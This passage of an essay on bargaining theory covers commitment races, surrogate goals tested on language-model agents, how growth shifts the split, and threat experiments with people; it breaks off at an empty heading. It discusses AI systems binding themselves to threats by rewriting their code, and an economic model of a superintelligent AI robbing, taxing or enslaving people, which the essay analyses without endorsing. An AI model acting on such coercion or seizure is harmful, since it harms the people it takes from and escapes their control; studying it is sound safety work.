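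*The Commitment Races problem* answers several objections. One is that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. Another is that damaging fights are rare among people. But people can't easily bind themselves for life. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but couldn't bind herself to do it. An AI system might bind itself permanently by changing its code, and might find it easier to prove that it had. Its victims might also find it harder to retaliate.

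A stronger reply is that winning a commitment race gains an agent nothing if nobody gives in to it. If the paperclip side follows Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes refusing unfair demands, the staple side can't expect more than its fair share, however early it commits. But the rule can't change a demand that the staple side fixed before learning about it, perhaps in the hope that others would give in. The rule also commits the paperclip side to a standard of fairness, and two cautious agents may have different standards. Kokotajlo does not claim to be certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. How serious they are depends largely on how many agents give in to whoever committed first.

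### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to reduce the harm done when threats fail, as they sometimes will. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post. A surrogate goal is a decoy that an agent defends as strongly as its real goal, although the person or system the agent represents doesn't care about it.

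Suppose the staple side can destroy 1/4 of a unit of paperclips at no cost to itself. A surrogate goal would work as follows:

1. The paperclip side sends an agent to bargain for it.
2. It gives the agent an extra goal, which is to stop the staple side from doing something harmless that would cost the staple side just as much as the real threat. Painting some staples blue would do, if the paint is free.
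3. The agent responds to a threat to paint staples exactly as it would to a threat to destroy 1/4 of a unit of paperclips. It gives in to the same demands, equally often.
4. The staple side can now get as much by threatening to paint staples as by threatening to destroy paperclips.
5. If the agent refuses and the staple side carries out its threat, the staples turn blue and the paperclips survive.

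With the variable-threat solution from earlier, the results are:

| | Staples and paperclips if they agree | Staples and paperclips if the staple side carries out its threat |
|---|---|---|
| Without the decoy | 3/4 and 5/8 | 1/3 and 5/12 |
| With the decoy | 3/4 and 5/8 | 1/3 and 2/3 |

The decoy protects the paperclip side only when there is no deal. It doesn't help that side get a better deal, because the staple side has as much leverage as before. In principle, the same device also works for withholding. If the paperclip side's agent minded the paint as much as losing the nested paperclips, the staple side could threaten to paint its staples but still nest paperclips in them. The paperclip side would then get 5/6 even if bargaining broke down.

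At step 4, however, the staple side has no reason to threaten the decoy rather than real paperclips. The paperclip side could create a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against real paperclips. But if the staple side overlooked the decoy and threatened real paperclips anyway, the agent would refuse more often than the paperclip side wanted.

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer placed surrogate goals in a wider class they called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents play a game that leave every side at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting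 the territory as it would have had of winning the war. They have to agree on each side's chance of winning, but they don't have to agree that those odds are fair.

The parties might still disagree about which improvement to adopt. One might accept only a lottery that matches the odds of war, and the other only a coin toss. The same article describes a partial solution that DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed in 2024. If agents can read each other's code, know each other's payoffs and commit independently, then under mild assumptions about their beliefs, each has an incentive to adopt a strategy that guarantees both sides a minimum. Each side's minimum is what it would get from the efficient deal that is worst for it. In the staples example, the paperclip side would get 1/2 a unit even if it handed over all its matter, so the guarantee would rule out the breakdown that leaves it with 5/12,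 but not an ordinary fight in which it expects 2/3.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, carried out what they believe is the first experiment on the idea. Their decoy was the threatener's own money. The aim was to make a language model respond to a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would to a threat to spend $100 on harming the person it was advising. They compared four methods:

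- **Prompting:** instructions explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training taught the model to answer both kinds of threat in the same way.
- **Three steps:** one prompt asked whether a text contained a threat to burn money. A second asked the model to rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one. A third asked for a response to the rewritten text.
- **Three steps with a trained translator:** the second step used a model fine-tuned for rewriting threats.

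Each of the three steps took place in a separate conversation, so when the model chose its response, it saw only an ordinary threat and couldn't reason that burning money would hurt nobody it cared about.

The researchers tested the methods on 101 scenarios generated with GPT-4 and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about his business, and the decoy threat is to burn as much money as the rumours would cost to spread. Every scenario also included a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the decoy threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one.

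Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and plain prompting did much worse. This order was the same across the models tested. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable three-step results.

A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. An agent that cared about all burning of money might, for example, waste resources campaigning against an artwork that burned banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The table gives their rough estimates of how much each method changed the probability that the model would act to prevent the burning.

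| Method | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning before the answer | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. With plain prompting, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some tests, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 did as well as before. The researchers favoured the three-step method because it was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects.

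The experiment shows that a model can treat a decoy like the real thing, but the test was narrow. The models could only give in or refuse, and no threatener took part, so the experiment didn't test whether a threatener would choose the decoy. Some models at first refused every threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones. The researchers had to write detailed instructions about which threats deserved a concession to get sensible behaviour they could copy. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might follow a plain prompt better.

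### Making the decoy credible

A decoy protects the paperclip side only if the staple side believes the agent will defend the decoy. The staple side knows that blue paint does the paperclip side no harm, so it has good reason to suspect that the agent will ignore a threat to use it. If it suspects this, it will threaten the paperclips instead. The agent must therefore be bound to give in to harmless threats as often as harmful ones, and must be able to prove that it is bound this way. Oesterheld and colleagues list this as a requirement, but their experiment does not test it.

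Agents that can read each other's code could check for a surrogate goal directly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers commitments that others can verify only afterwards. In some cases it gives efficient ways to tell whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but in others the problem is computationally hard.

A decoy comes too late if the staple side has already bound itself to destroy paperclips after any refusal. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans for testing whether models behave or reason in ways that would rule them out.

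## How a growing pie changes the split

Decoys reduce the harm when a bargain fails, while growth might make failure less likely, because two sides with more to share have more to lose by fighting. Growth's effect on the split depends on its source, which may be an invention that one side has and the other can't match, or more matter for both. It may also depend on whether someone has to invest in an improvement before the talks begin, and on whether the growth takes years, since the balance of power can shift in the meantime.

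### Growth that only one side can supply

In the staples example, only the staple side can nest paperclips, and most of the calculations so far have used a nesting ratio, k, of 0.5. The table shows Nash's solution for other values of k, with a fight as the fallback. It also shows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

| k | Nash: staples | Nash: paperclips | Kalai-Smorodinsky: staples | Kalai-Smorodinsky: paperclips |
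|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Both sides gain from each improvement, but a steadily growing share of the matter becomes staples. As k rises, the paperclip side loses less by giving up a unit of matter, so it can give up more. At k = 0.8, Nash's solution turns all the matter into staples. The staple side then has three times what it could expect from a fight, while the paperclip side has only a fifth more than it could expect from one. Beyond that point, no matter is left to hand over, so any further growth goes to the paperclip side.

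Other rules divide the growth differently. Under the ROSE value, the staple side stays at 1/3 and the paperclip side gets the whole benefit, which brings it to 0.93 at k = 0.8. If fighting is only an outside option, the staple side takes the whole benefit until it has all the matter, which happens at k = 2/3.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution matches Nash's up to k = 2/3. From there on, the staple side's best possible deal would give it all the matter, so it can't get more however good the design becomes. This limit holds down its share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but not under Nash's. At k = 0.8, the largest possible gains are 2/3 of a unit of staples for the staple side and 4/15 of a unit of paperclips for the paperclip side. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side two thirds of its largest possible gain.

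In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky derived this solution from four axioms, as Nash had done with his. They replaced Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Suppose one side's range of possible payoffs stays the same, but the other side could now get more than before at each of those payoffs. Monotonicity requires that the other side not end up worse off.

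Nash's solution can leave one side worse off when the pie grows. Suppose Anju and Bharat are choosing a plan for a joint business, and both get nothing if they can't agree. They can't pay each other, but they can choose between plans by lottery. One plan is worth 100 to Anju and nothing to Bharat, another is worth 100 to Bharat and nothing to Anju, and a compromise is worth 60 to each. Nash's solution is the compromise. They then find a plan worth 100 to Anju and 50 to Bharat. Its product of gains is 5,000, compared with 3,600 for the compromise, so Nash's solution switches to the new plan and Bharat's gain falls from 60 to 50.

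Yet the discovery improved his options. Before it, he could get at most 60 if Anju got 60. Now a lottery with a 60% chance of the new plan and a 40% chance of his favourite gives her 60 and him 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each of them about 67, so both would gain.

Under Nash's solution, Bharat would have a reason to hide or sabotage the new plan. Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, mention this kind of incentive as a reason to want a rule under which nobody loses from better technology. In their model, two people divide a stock of inputs and then produce separately. Only one efficient rule treats people with identical utilities equally and never leaves anyone worse off when technology improves, and it gives both people the same utility. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't always do that, so it protects people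 from some losses but not all.

Equalizing utilities requires a common scale, and Nash designed his theory to work without one. Chen and Maskin suggest assigning a utility of 1 to each person's best conceivable outcome under any technology. If a full unit of staples and a full unit of paperclips both count as 1, and the rule equalizes gains over the fallback, then k = 0.8 gives 0.56 units of staples and 0.89 units of paperclips.

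### More for both sides

Suppose nobody invents anything, but there turns out to be a thousand times as much matter. If both sides value matter linearly, every quantity in the table grows a thousandfold, so the shares stay the same and fighting is as attractive as before. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) finds that when two people divide a single good and more of it becomes available, both gain under Nash's solution and under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

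Growth matters more when each additional unit is worth less than the last. Suppose each side values R units of matter at ln(1 + R), where ln is the natural logarithm, and each has an even chance of winning everything in a fight. Fighting is worth 50% of total victory, however much matter there is. An equal split is worth 58% of total victory if there is 1 unit to divide, 75% if there are 10, and 90% if there are 1,000.

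This makes settling more attractive but hardly changes the terms. If the odds are two to one against the weaker side, as in the staples example without nesting, Nash's solution gives that side between 33% and about 35% of the matter, however much there is.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk about the effects of advanced AI, Drexler (2018) argued that very large growth could make rivals' goals compatible. Suppose two parties start with half a unit each. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other drops to 0.15 units. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that gets only 10% still has 200 times what it started with. Drexler calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto's idea of a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

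Trying to take almost everything also risks conflict, and growth can make that risk less worth taking. Suppose, in an example that is not Drexler's, that a party can accept half of the new total or try to seize 90% of it, and that it keeps only its original half unit if the attempt fails. If it values resources by their logarithm and the total grows by 50%, the attempt is worth making as long as the chance of failure is below 59%. If the total grows a thousandfold, an 8% chance of failure is enough to make the attempt a mistake.

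The argument depends on the parties making one decision that covers all the growth. A 2024 article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, points out that a series of small decisions differs from a single large one. A thousandfold increase could arrive as 17 steps of about 50% each. If the parties had to divide the gains at every step, each decision could be nearly as tempting as the one with a 59% threshold. The parties would also have to understand the prospects in advance, and Drexler thought most policymakers in 2018 did not take such growth seriously.

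The 2024 article concedes that people who care about relative status would still compete, although high living standards for everyone would help somewhat. It describes a desire for power over others as a more serious problem. It also assumes that each side can defend itself even if the other has far more resources, which it says is possible but needs more study.

Agents that value the 900th unit as much as the first, such as a paperclip maximizer, are a harder case. In the gamble above, a paperclip maximizer would try to seize 90% after thousandfold growth unless the attempt would fail more than 44% of the time. Groups with more ordinary tastes might start to behave similarly once growth had met their easily satisfied wants.

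Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a way for even these agents to gain. Suppose each of a million people values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values. If each spends only on simulations of themselves, nobody else benefits. If they all agree to produce the common good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have made alone, so everyone is a thousand times better off. The gain depends on how many people take part. With only two equally wealthy agents, the agreement just doubles the common good, so each gains only if it values that good more than half as much as its own favourite.

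### Growth that someone must pay for

So far we have assumed that the staple side already knows how to nest paperclips. If it must first pay to develop the design, the bargaining rule also affects whether the design gets developed at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one party pays for an investment and the other can then demand part of the benefit without having shared the cost.

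Suppose the design has k = 0.5 and the staple side must use 0.1 units of staples to develop it before the talks. Measured in staples, nesting adds 1/3 of a unit to what the two sides can share, so the design is worth developing. Under Nash's solution, the staple side gets half of this, or 1/6, for a net gain of about 0.07. If development took 0.2 units, the design would still be worth developing for the two sides together, but the staple side would not develop it because its share would be only 1/6.

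The ROSE value makes the problem worse. It gives the staple side nothing extra for plain nesting, so the staple side would refuse to spend even 0.1. If fighting is instead an outside option, the staple side keeps the full 1/3 and will develop any design that is worth its cost.

The baker mentioned earlier faces the same problem, since the ROSE value has his customer, Alice, pay only about one cent for a finished loaf. The proposed solution is for him to phone her before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice is sure she will want bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying either $1.01 regardless or $2.02 only if she wants it. The deal gets more complicated if she doesn't know how much she will want the bread, because each possible Alice would like the others to pay more of the cost.

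The staple side could make a similar contract before developing its design. The paperclip side would promise an extra tenth of the matter, giving the staple side 0.43 units of staples, or 1/3 after subtracting what it put into the design. The paperclip side would get about 0.78 units of paperclips, which is still much better than 2/3. But once the design existed, the paperclip side would prefer to bargain again, so the promise must be binding. It is also hard to write a contract for an invention that nobody has thought of yet.

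Too much bargaining power can leave a party worse off. In *Integrative Negotiation*, Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024) studied two players who first spend effort looking for a better solution and then divide the gains according to their bargaining power. They cite management theorist Mary Parker Follett's 1925 story about two sisters who each took half of an orange. One needed only the peel and the other only the juice, so a little more discussion would have given both everything they wanted.

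In this model, a player with more power gets a larger share of the gains, but the other player has less reason to help find them. Beyond some point, the powerful player loses more from the weaker search than it gains from its larger share. This happens even though the players choose openly and together how much to search. Chang and colleagues also find that the two can sometimes do better if they are not allowed to pay each other, because bargaining power no longer affects the search.

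The design that costs 0.1 shows the same effect. The paperclip side does best with 70% of the surplus, which leaves the staple side just enough to cover its costs. If the paperclip side could insist on 71%, the staple side would never develop the design and there would be no surplus to share.

### Paying for weapons

A bargaining rule can also encourage spending that makes the pie smaller. For example, the coco value can give the staple side more matter if it spends on a weapon than if it spends on nesting, even though only nesting produces anything.

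Weapons that improve a side's chance of winning a fight also help that side under the ROSE value, because the odds of winning determine how much matter each side starts with. Growth can make such weapons more useful. Without nesting, the staple side gets another 1% of the matter for each percentage point added to its chance of winning. At k = 0.5, it gets another 1.5% under Nash's solution and another 2% if fighting is an outside option.

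Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, compared how much waste different rules cause. In their model, two agents claim the same land. Each divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods. More guns mean a better chance of winning a fight, but the agents always prefer to settle, so the guns affect only the terms. The researchers compared the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with two other rules for settling:

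- **Split the surplus:** both sides gain equally over what they would expect from a fight.
- **Equal sacrifice:** both sides fall equally far short of the best settlement they could hope for.

If the two agents are alike, each gets half the land under any of these rules, so all the guns are wasted. They make the most guns when they split the surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice. When they split the surplus, a gun directly improves its owner's claim, while both sides bear the loss of output. Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps only by lowering the rival's best possible outcome, and it also lowers its owner's because it uses up labour.

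Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can have real effects, even among people who keep weapons. They suggest that diplomats and strike negotiators may help maintain such norms by calling threats inappropriate. In their numerical examples, equal sacrifice remained best for both sides unless the two were very different or had little at stake. In those cases, there was sometimes no rule that both would prefer.

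Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, added Nash's solution to the comparison and let the two sides trade after a settlement. War rules out trade, so peace also brings the gains from trade. The table uses their model to show how much of its resources each of two identical countries would spend on guns.

| How the countries settle the dispute | If trade doubles output | If trade raises output by 41% |
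|---|---|---|
| War | 50% | 50% |
| Split the surplus | 33%, or none | 41% |
| Nash's solution | 20% | 37% |
| Equal sacrifice | None | 31% |

Larger gains from trade reduce arming under all the peaceful rules, and under equal sacrifice they can end it. When trade is valuable enough, neither country would want to take as much as its rival could bear to lose, because a poor rival has little to trade. Each country's best possible settlement then no longer depends on its guns, so it has no reason to build any. If the countries split the surplus, they may also remain unarmed, but only if each expects the other to do so. Under Nash's solution, the countries always have some reason to arm.

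In this model, neither country ever wants to start a war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that this may not hold if the dispute continues over several periods. The countries can't commit to how they will divide the resource later, so they may have to keep arming if they stay at peace, whereas winning a war could remove the rival for good.

### Growth while power shifts

The political scientist Robert Powell treated this kind of problem as a general cause of war in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The danger is greatest when shifts in power are large and rapid.

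In the earlier four-year example, with $100 to divide each year, B attacked at once because A's odds of winning were about to rise from 50% to 90%. B would have waited if A's odds had risen to no more than 67% and A had let B have the whole $100 in the first year.

Now suppose the pie grows to $200 a year after the first year.

| The pie | What B expects from fighting at once | Highest later odds for A at which B waits |
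|---|---|---|
| $100 every year | $180 | 67% |
| $100, then $200 a year | $330 | 58% |
| The same, but a war in the first year prevents the growth | $180 | 83% |

Growth makes peace more fragile here because A can compensate B only with what exists in the first year. As the later years become more valuable, that compensation covers less of what B stands to lose. Growth has the opposite effect if it depends on peace, as it does when war interrupts trade, because an attack by B would destroy much of what B was fighting for.

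Both sides could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance how to divide future growth, if they could bind themselves to the agreement. Tomasik thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before anyone sends out self-replicating probes to settle other galaxies. The factions could each take a region, or agree on a single mix of goals for every probe to carry. With a common mix, no faction would have a reason to colonize more than its fair share.

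Negotiating later would be very slow. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is 110 million light-years across, so a single round of talks at its centre would take about 110 million years. Agents would also struggle to check what distant galaxies were doing. Tomasik suggests that every galaxy could contain a balance of factions, which would monitor one another locally. But an early agreement would last only if the agents kept the same goals for billions of years, and Tomasik doubts they could.

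### Trade when one side could take everything

If power shifts far enough, one side may be able to take whatever it wants. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks whether a superintelligent AI would still have a reason to trade with people. The AI in the model places no value on human welfare. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson starts with people in a fairly strong position, then weakens that position step by step.

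If governments can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than the theft would, the AI buys its zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient AI will then take less in order to keep them. If people can't leave, the AI still has a reason not to take everything, because people who expect to lose all they make will produce less. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, s what it can take in each later period, and T what it would get in every period from a moderate tax. If δ is its discount factor, it prefers the tax when

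δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6, the AI taxes people when δ is at least 0.5.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on what it could do with stolen goods. If it could invest them and more than double its resources every period, zinc today would be worth more than twice as much to it as zinc in the next period, so in this example it would take everything at once. Rapid growth, which Drexler hopes will favor peace, makes theft more attractive here.

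In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so stealing would not lose it any future tax revenue. People first choose how much to produce. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, there is too little to be worth stealing, and the AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. It pays if the trade, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much as ignoring them. If trade is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 4, it pays when its discount factor is at least 0.8.

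People can bargain over future output before they produce it, when the AI can't yet seize it. Their threat not to produce more is also credible by Selten's test, because if they expect the AI to take any surplus, they are better off not producing it.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. However, this assumes the AI needs what people produce. Thompson argues that even an AI better at making zinc might have more valuable uses for its computing power, so it would leave simple work to people. That gives the AI a reason to trade only if people keep the land, energy and ore they work with. The ore is already in the ground, so people can withhold only their labour. An AI that could seize the mines and build machines to work them would not need to pay anyone.

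The model also assumes that the AI would rather ignore people who produce little than rob them, because robbery would use energy and attention. That assumption fails if the AI wants the land they live on. In the model, the AI cannot take back its payment after people deliver the zinc, because the game ends at that point. The model also leaves out the labour that people could save by taking the payment and producing nothing.

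Thompson considers two harsher possibilities. An AI might enslave people, in which case a patient one would feed, educate and care for them if this raised their output. But forced labour would take away their ability to withhold work, which is what made the AI pay them. Or an AI might need nothing from people and harm them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, but this would work only if they had something it wanted. The staple side's leverage would likewise disappear if the paperclip side could put paperclips into the staples itself.

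## What people and AI agents do with threats

In most of the theories so far, both sides know what a threat is worth and reach a deal before anyone carries it out. Experiments with people, and more recently with agents built on language models, test whether real bargainers behave this way.

### The trucking game

In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published a much-imitated experiment on bargainers who can hurt each other. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) describes the design. Pairs of women ran two imaginary trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. Each player started with $4 and earned 60 cents for every delivery, minus 1 cent for each second the trip took. The short route included a stretch that only one truck could use at a time, so if the trucks met there, one had to back up. Each player also had a long road of her own, on which she lost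 10 cents a trip.

Some pairs had no gates. In others, Acme had a gate on the shared road and could close it to make Bolt turn back. In the rest, each player had a gate.

The profit margins were small. A trip on the long road lost 10 cents, so it must have taken about 70 seconds. PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* describes this road as 50% longer than the short one, so at the same speed a clear run on the short road would take about 47 seconds and earn about 13 cents. A standoff of about 13 seconds was enough to wipe out that profit.

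| Gates | The pair's combined result | How each player did |
|---|---|---|
| None | Profit | Both made money on average |
| Acme only | Loss | Both did worse than without gates, but Acme lost less than Bolt |
| Both players | Largest loss | Both did worse than when only Acme had a gate |

Nash's theory predicts none of these losses. The players would agree to share the road and leave the gates open, so the total profit would stay the same. A gate for Acme alone would give her a larger share, and gates for both players would cancel out, like the threats of the two mineral-water sellers. Bolt's result also conflicts with the axiom behind the coco value that a new option never makes its owner worse off, because when Acme had a gate, Bolt lost more money if she had one too.

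Unlike the players in Nash's game, these players couldn't sign a contract or pay each other, and in the first experiment they couldn't talk. They could threaten only by closing the gate, which already delayed the other player. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people can harm each other, but not what effect a clearly stated threat would have.

Deutsch and Krauss then let the players talk. According to *The Face of Bargaining*, this made no difference to the results. PsyBlog adds that the players, who were clerical and supervisory workers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found it hard to start a conversation with a stranger. When the experimenters required them to say something on each of the 20 trips, pairs with one gate did almost as well as pairs with none, but pairs with two gates still did badly. *The Face of Bargaining* relates these findings to the players' need to save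 face.

### Criticism and later versions

Mack (1969) reviews the early criticism in *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*. The players in the original experiment lost only imaginary money, which may have made standoffs more tempting. Borah repeated the experiment in 1963 and got similar results, but concluded that they were probably a side effect of the length of the long road and of differences that made the conditions hard to compare. Borah then added an electric shock to the bargaining. The shock did not significantly change the players' results, whether they understood it as a way to force the other player to yield, a threat of something unpleasant later, or neither.

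Other tests supported Deutsch and Krauss. Gallo replaced the moving trucks with a choice between taking the short road, waiting, and taking the long road, and a pilot study gave results much like the original ones. Froman and Cohen (1969) used a different bargaining game to avoid the problems that critics had found, and players again did worse when they could threaten each other.

In Meeker, Shure and Moore (1964), pairs who didn't use their threats earned more than pairs who did, but mainly because they included people already inclined to cooperate. Deutsch and Krauss's comparison doesn't have this weakness, because the experimenters decided who had a gate. Meeker and colleagues also suggested that a quick and consistent counter-threat may contain an aggressive player, while hesitation makes escalation more likely. This favours deciding on a firm policy of resistance beforehand over working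 one out under pressure.

Ramsey (1974), in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, summarizes how later versions of the experiment changed the result. Pairs earned more when the possible harm was smaller and when one player had much more power to harm than the other. Players who lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate. Talking helped more after a deadlock than before one, and players did better when the experimenters had taught them to propose fair deals.

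By 1973, Deutsch no longer thought that threats had to be destructive. People may accept a threat they consider legitimate, for example because the other side has a higher status or a greater need. If so, what counts as a threat matters in practice even for theories that don't need to distinguish threats from other moves. The paperclip side may put up less resistance to a demand for matter if it thinks the staple side has no duty to nest paperclips.

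### How far a fallback moves the split

While the trucking game measured the players' combined losses, other experiments have measured how parties divide a sum when one has better alternatives.

In a 1989 experiment, Binmore and colleagues tested whether an outside option works like a fallback, as conventionally predicted, or matters only when its owner would really leave the talks. The second prediction performed well compared with the first.

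This supports the view that only threats worth carrying out affect the outcome. But people who simply prefer equal splits might behave in much the same way, proposing half and offering more only to someone who could get more than half elsewhere. To distinguish this preference from strategic reasoning, an experiment has to vary who can leave and when.

*Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared two kinds of market in which players took turns making offers. In the "bazaar", only the player who received an offer could leave after rejecting it. In the "high-tech market", the player who had made the offer could leave too. In theory, this option makes the other player's threat to delay an agreement useless, so whoever makes the first offer should get much more in the high-tech market. The results confirmed the predictions only after Sloof allowed for a significant fraction of participants who disliked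 inequality, so strategic reasoning had some effect but didn't explain everyone's behaviour.

True fallbacks also have less effect than theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) randomly assigned participants unequal fallbacks that changed from round to round, as did their opponents. Everyone knew both fallbacks and the sum they were dividing. Participants responded to changes in their own fallback, and to changes in the other player's, only about half as much as the half-unit rule predicts.

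If Anju and Bharat behaved like this, and would split the $750 equally with equal fallbacks, each $1 difference between their fallbacks would shift 25 cents, instead of 50, to the person with the better fallback.

| Fallbacks | Anju's share by the half-unit rule | Anju's share with half the response |
|---|---|---|
| $50 and $400 | $200 | $287.50 |
| $30 and $300, if she threatens to file her complaint | $240 | $307.50 |

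The threat would bring her $20 instead of $40. She would still gain from it, but a smaller reward gives people less reason to look for ways to hurt each other.

The weak response appeared in early and late rounds, so inexperience doesn't explain it. It also appeared whether participants could bargain freely or each just stated a demand, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that standard models of self-interested players can't explain it, even if the players dislike risk. A model in which players sometimes make mistakes had mixed success. A simple model in which players also care about what the other person gets could explain the main results.

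The experiment supports Nash on one point, since participants responded to both players' fallbacks in the direction he predicted. But the fallbacks were assigned at random, so nobody had earned a good one or created a bad one for the other player. People might respond more to a fallback its owner had worked for, and less to one created by a threat. Concern for the other side also wouldn't restrain an agent that wants only staples.

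### Threats people should not believe

By Selten's test, a player who cares only about money will never pay to punish someone after a refusal, so threats to do so should have no effect. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith tested this in *Threats* (2019) with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. The first player either shared $20 on terms that favoured the second player or grabbed an extra $10. After a grab, the second player could accept what was left or punish the first player by reducing both payoffs to zero. The experiment used five versions of the payoffs.

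| If the first player shares: first and second player get | If the first player grabs: first and second player get | Cost to the second player of taking $1 from the first |
|---|---|---|
| $9 and $11 | $19 and $1 | 5 cents |
| $8 and $12 | $18 and $2 | 11 cents |
| $7 and $13 | $17 and $3 | 18 cents |
| $6 and $14 | $16 and $4 | 25 cents |
| $5 and $15 | $15 and $5 | 33 cents |

In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first player a message in their own words. In one form of the game, the message came before the first player's choice. In another, the first player had to grab twice, and the second player could reply after the first attempt. Participants played 20 rounds and switched opponents after each one, and the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random.

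Although nothing bound people to carry out their threats, the threats made first players less likely to grab and second players more likely to punish a grab.

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this by anger. In their model, people become frustrated when they get less than they expected, and the more frustrated they are, the more they will pay to hurt someone. The amount a person will pay to take away $1 is the shortfall in dollars multiplied by θ, a measure of how easily that person gets angry. A second player who fully expected the first player to share is $10 short after a grab, so if θ is 0.02, that player will pay up to 20 cents to take away each dollar. That is enough to punish in the first three versions in the table but not in the last two. A second player who expected a grab isn't frustrated and accepts.

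Making a threat can therefore make it credible. A second player who says they will punish a grab comes to expect a share, and so becomes angrier if the first player grabs. Anju could make this kind of commitment without leaving money with a friend. Selten's test still works if the payoffs include anger as well as money, but then nobody can apply it without knowing how angry the threatener would be.

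Dufwenberg and colleagues also review earlier experiments. Croson and colleagues (2003) found that people who threatened to reject low offers in an ultimatum game received higher offers, and were also more likely to reject low ones. Masclet and colleagues (2013) found that threats of punishment made people contribute more to a shared fund, but the effect weakened with repetition. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) found less evidence that people mean their threats. Participants in their experiment on the hold-up problem tended to keep their promises, but they made only nine threats and carried out one of the five they had a chance to act on.

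*The Norm of Equity as a Factor* (Michelini, 1973) reviewed research on deterrence and found that many results supported the idea that threats deter, but that threats also frequently had negative consequences. All of this evidence comes from games with small stakes. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, punishing someone cost at most $5. The staple side is threatening to give up every staple it could ever make, and it would need far more anger, or some other way to bind itself, to make that threat credible.

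Committing oneself before a negotiation may prevent fewer agreements than theory predicts. *To Commit or not to Commit?* tests a model by Konrad and Thum in which two parties negotiate over a shared project and neither knows the other's costs. The model predicts that they will agree less often if one commits itself beforehand. In the laboratory, this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for participants who weren't simply maximizing their payoffs, though the test may have been too weak to detect it.

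### Language models with unequal fallbacks

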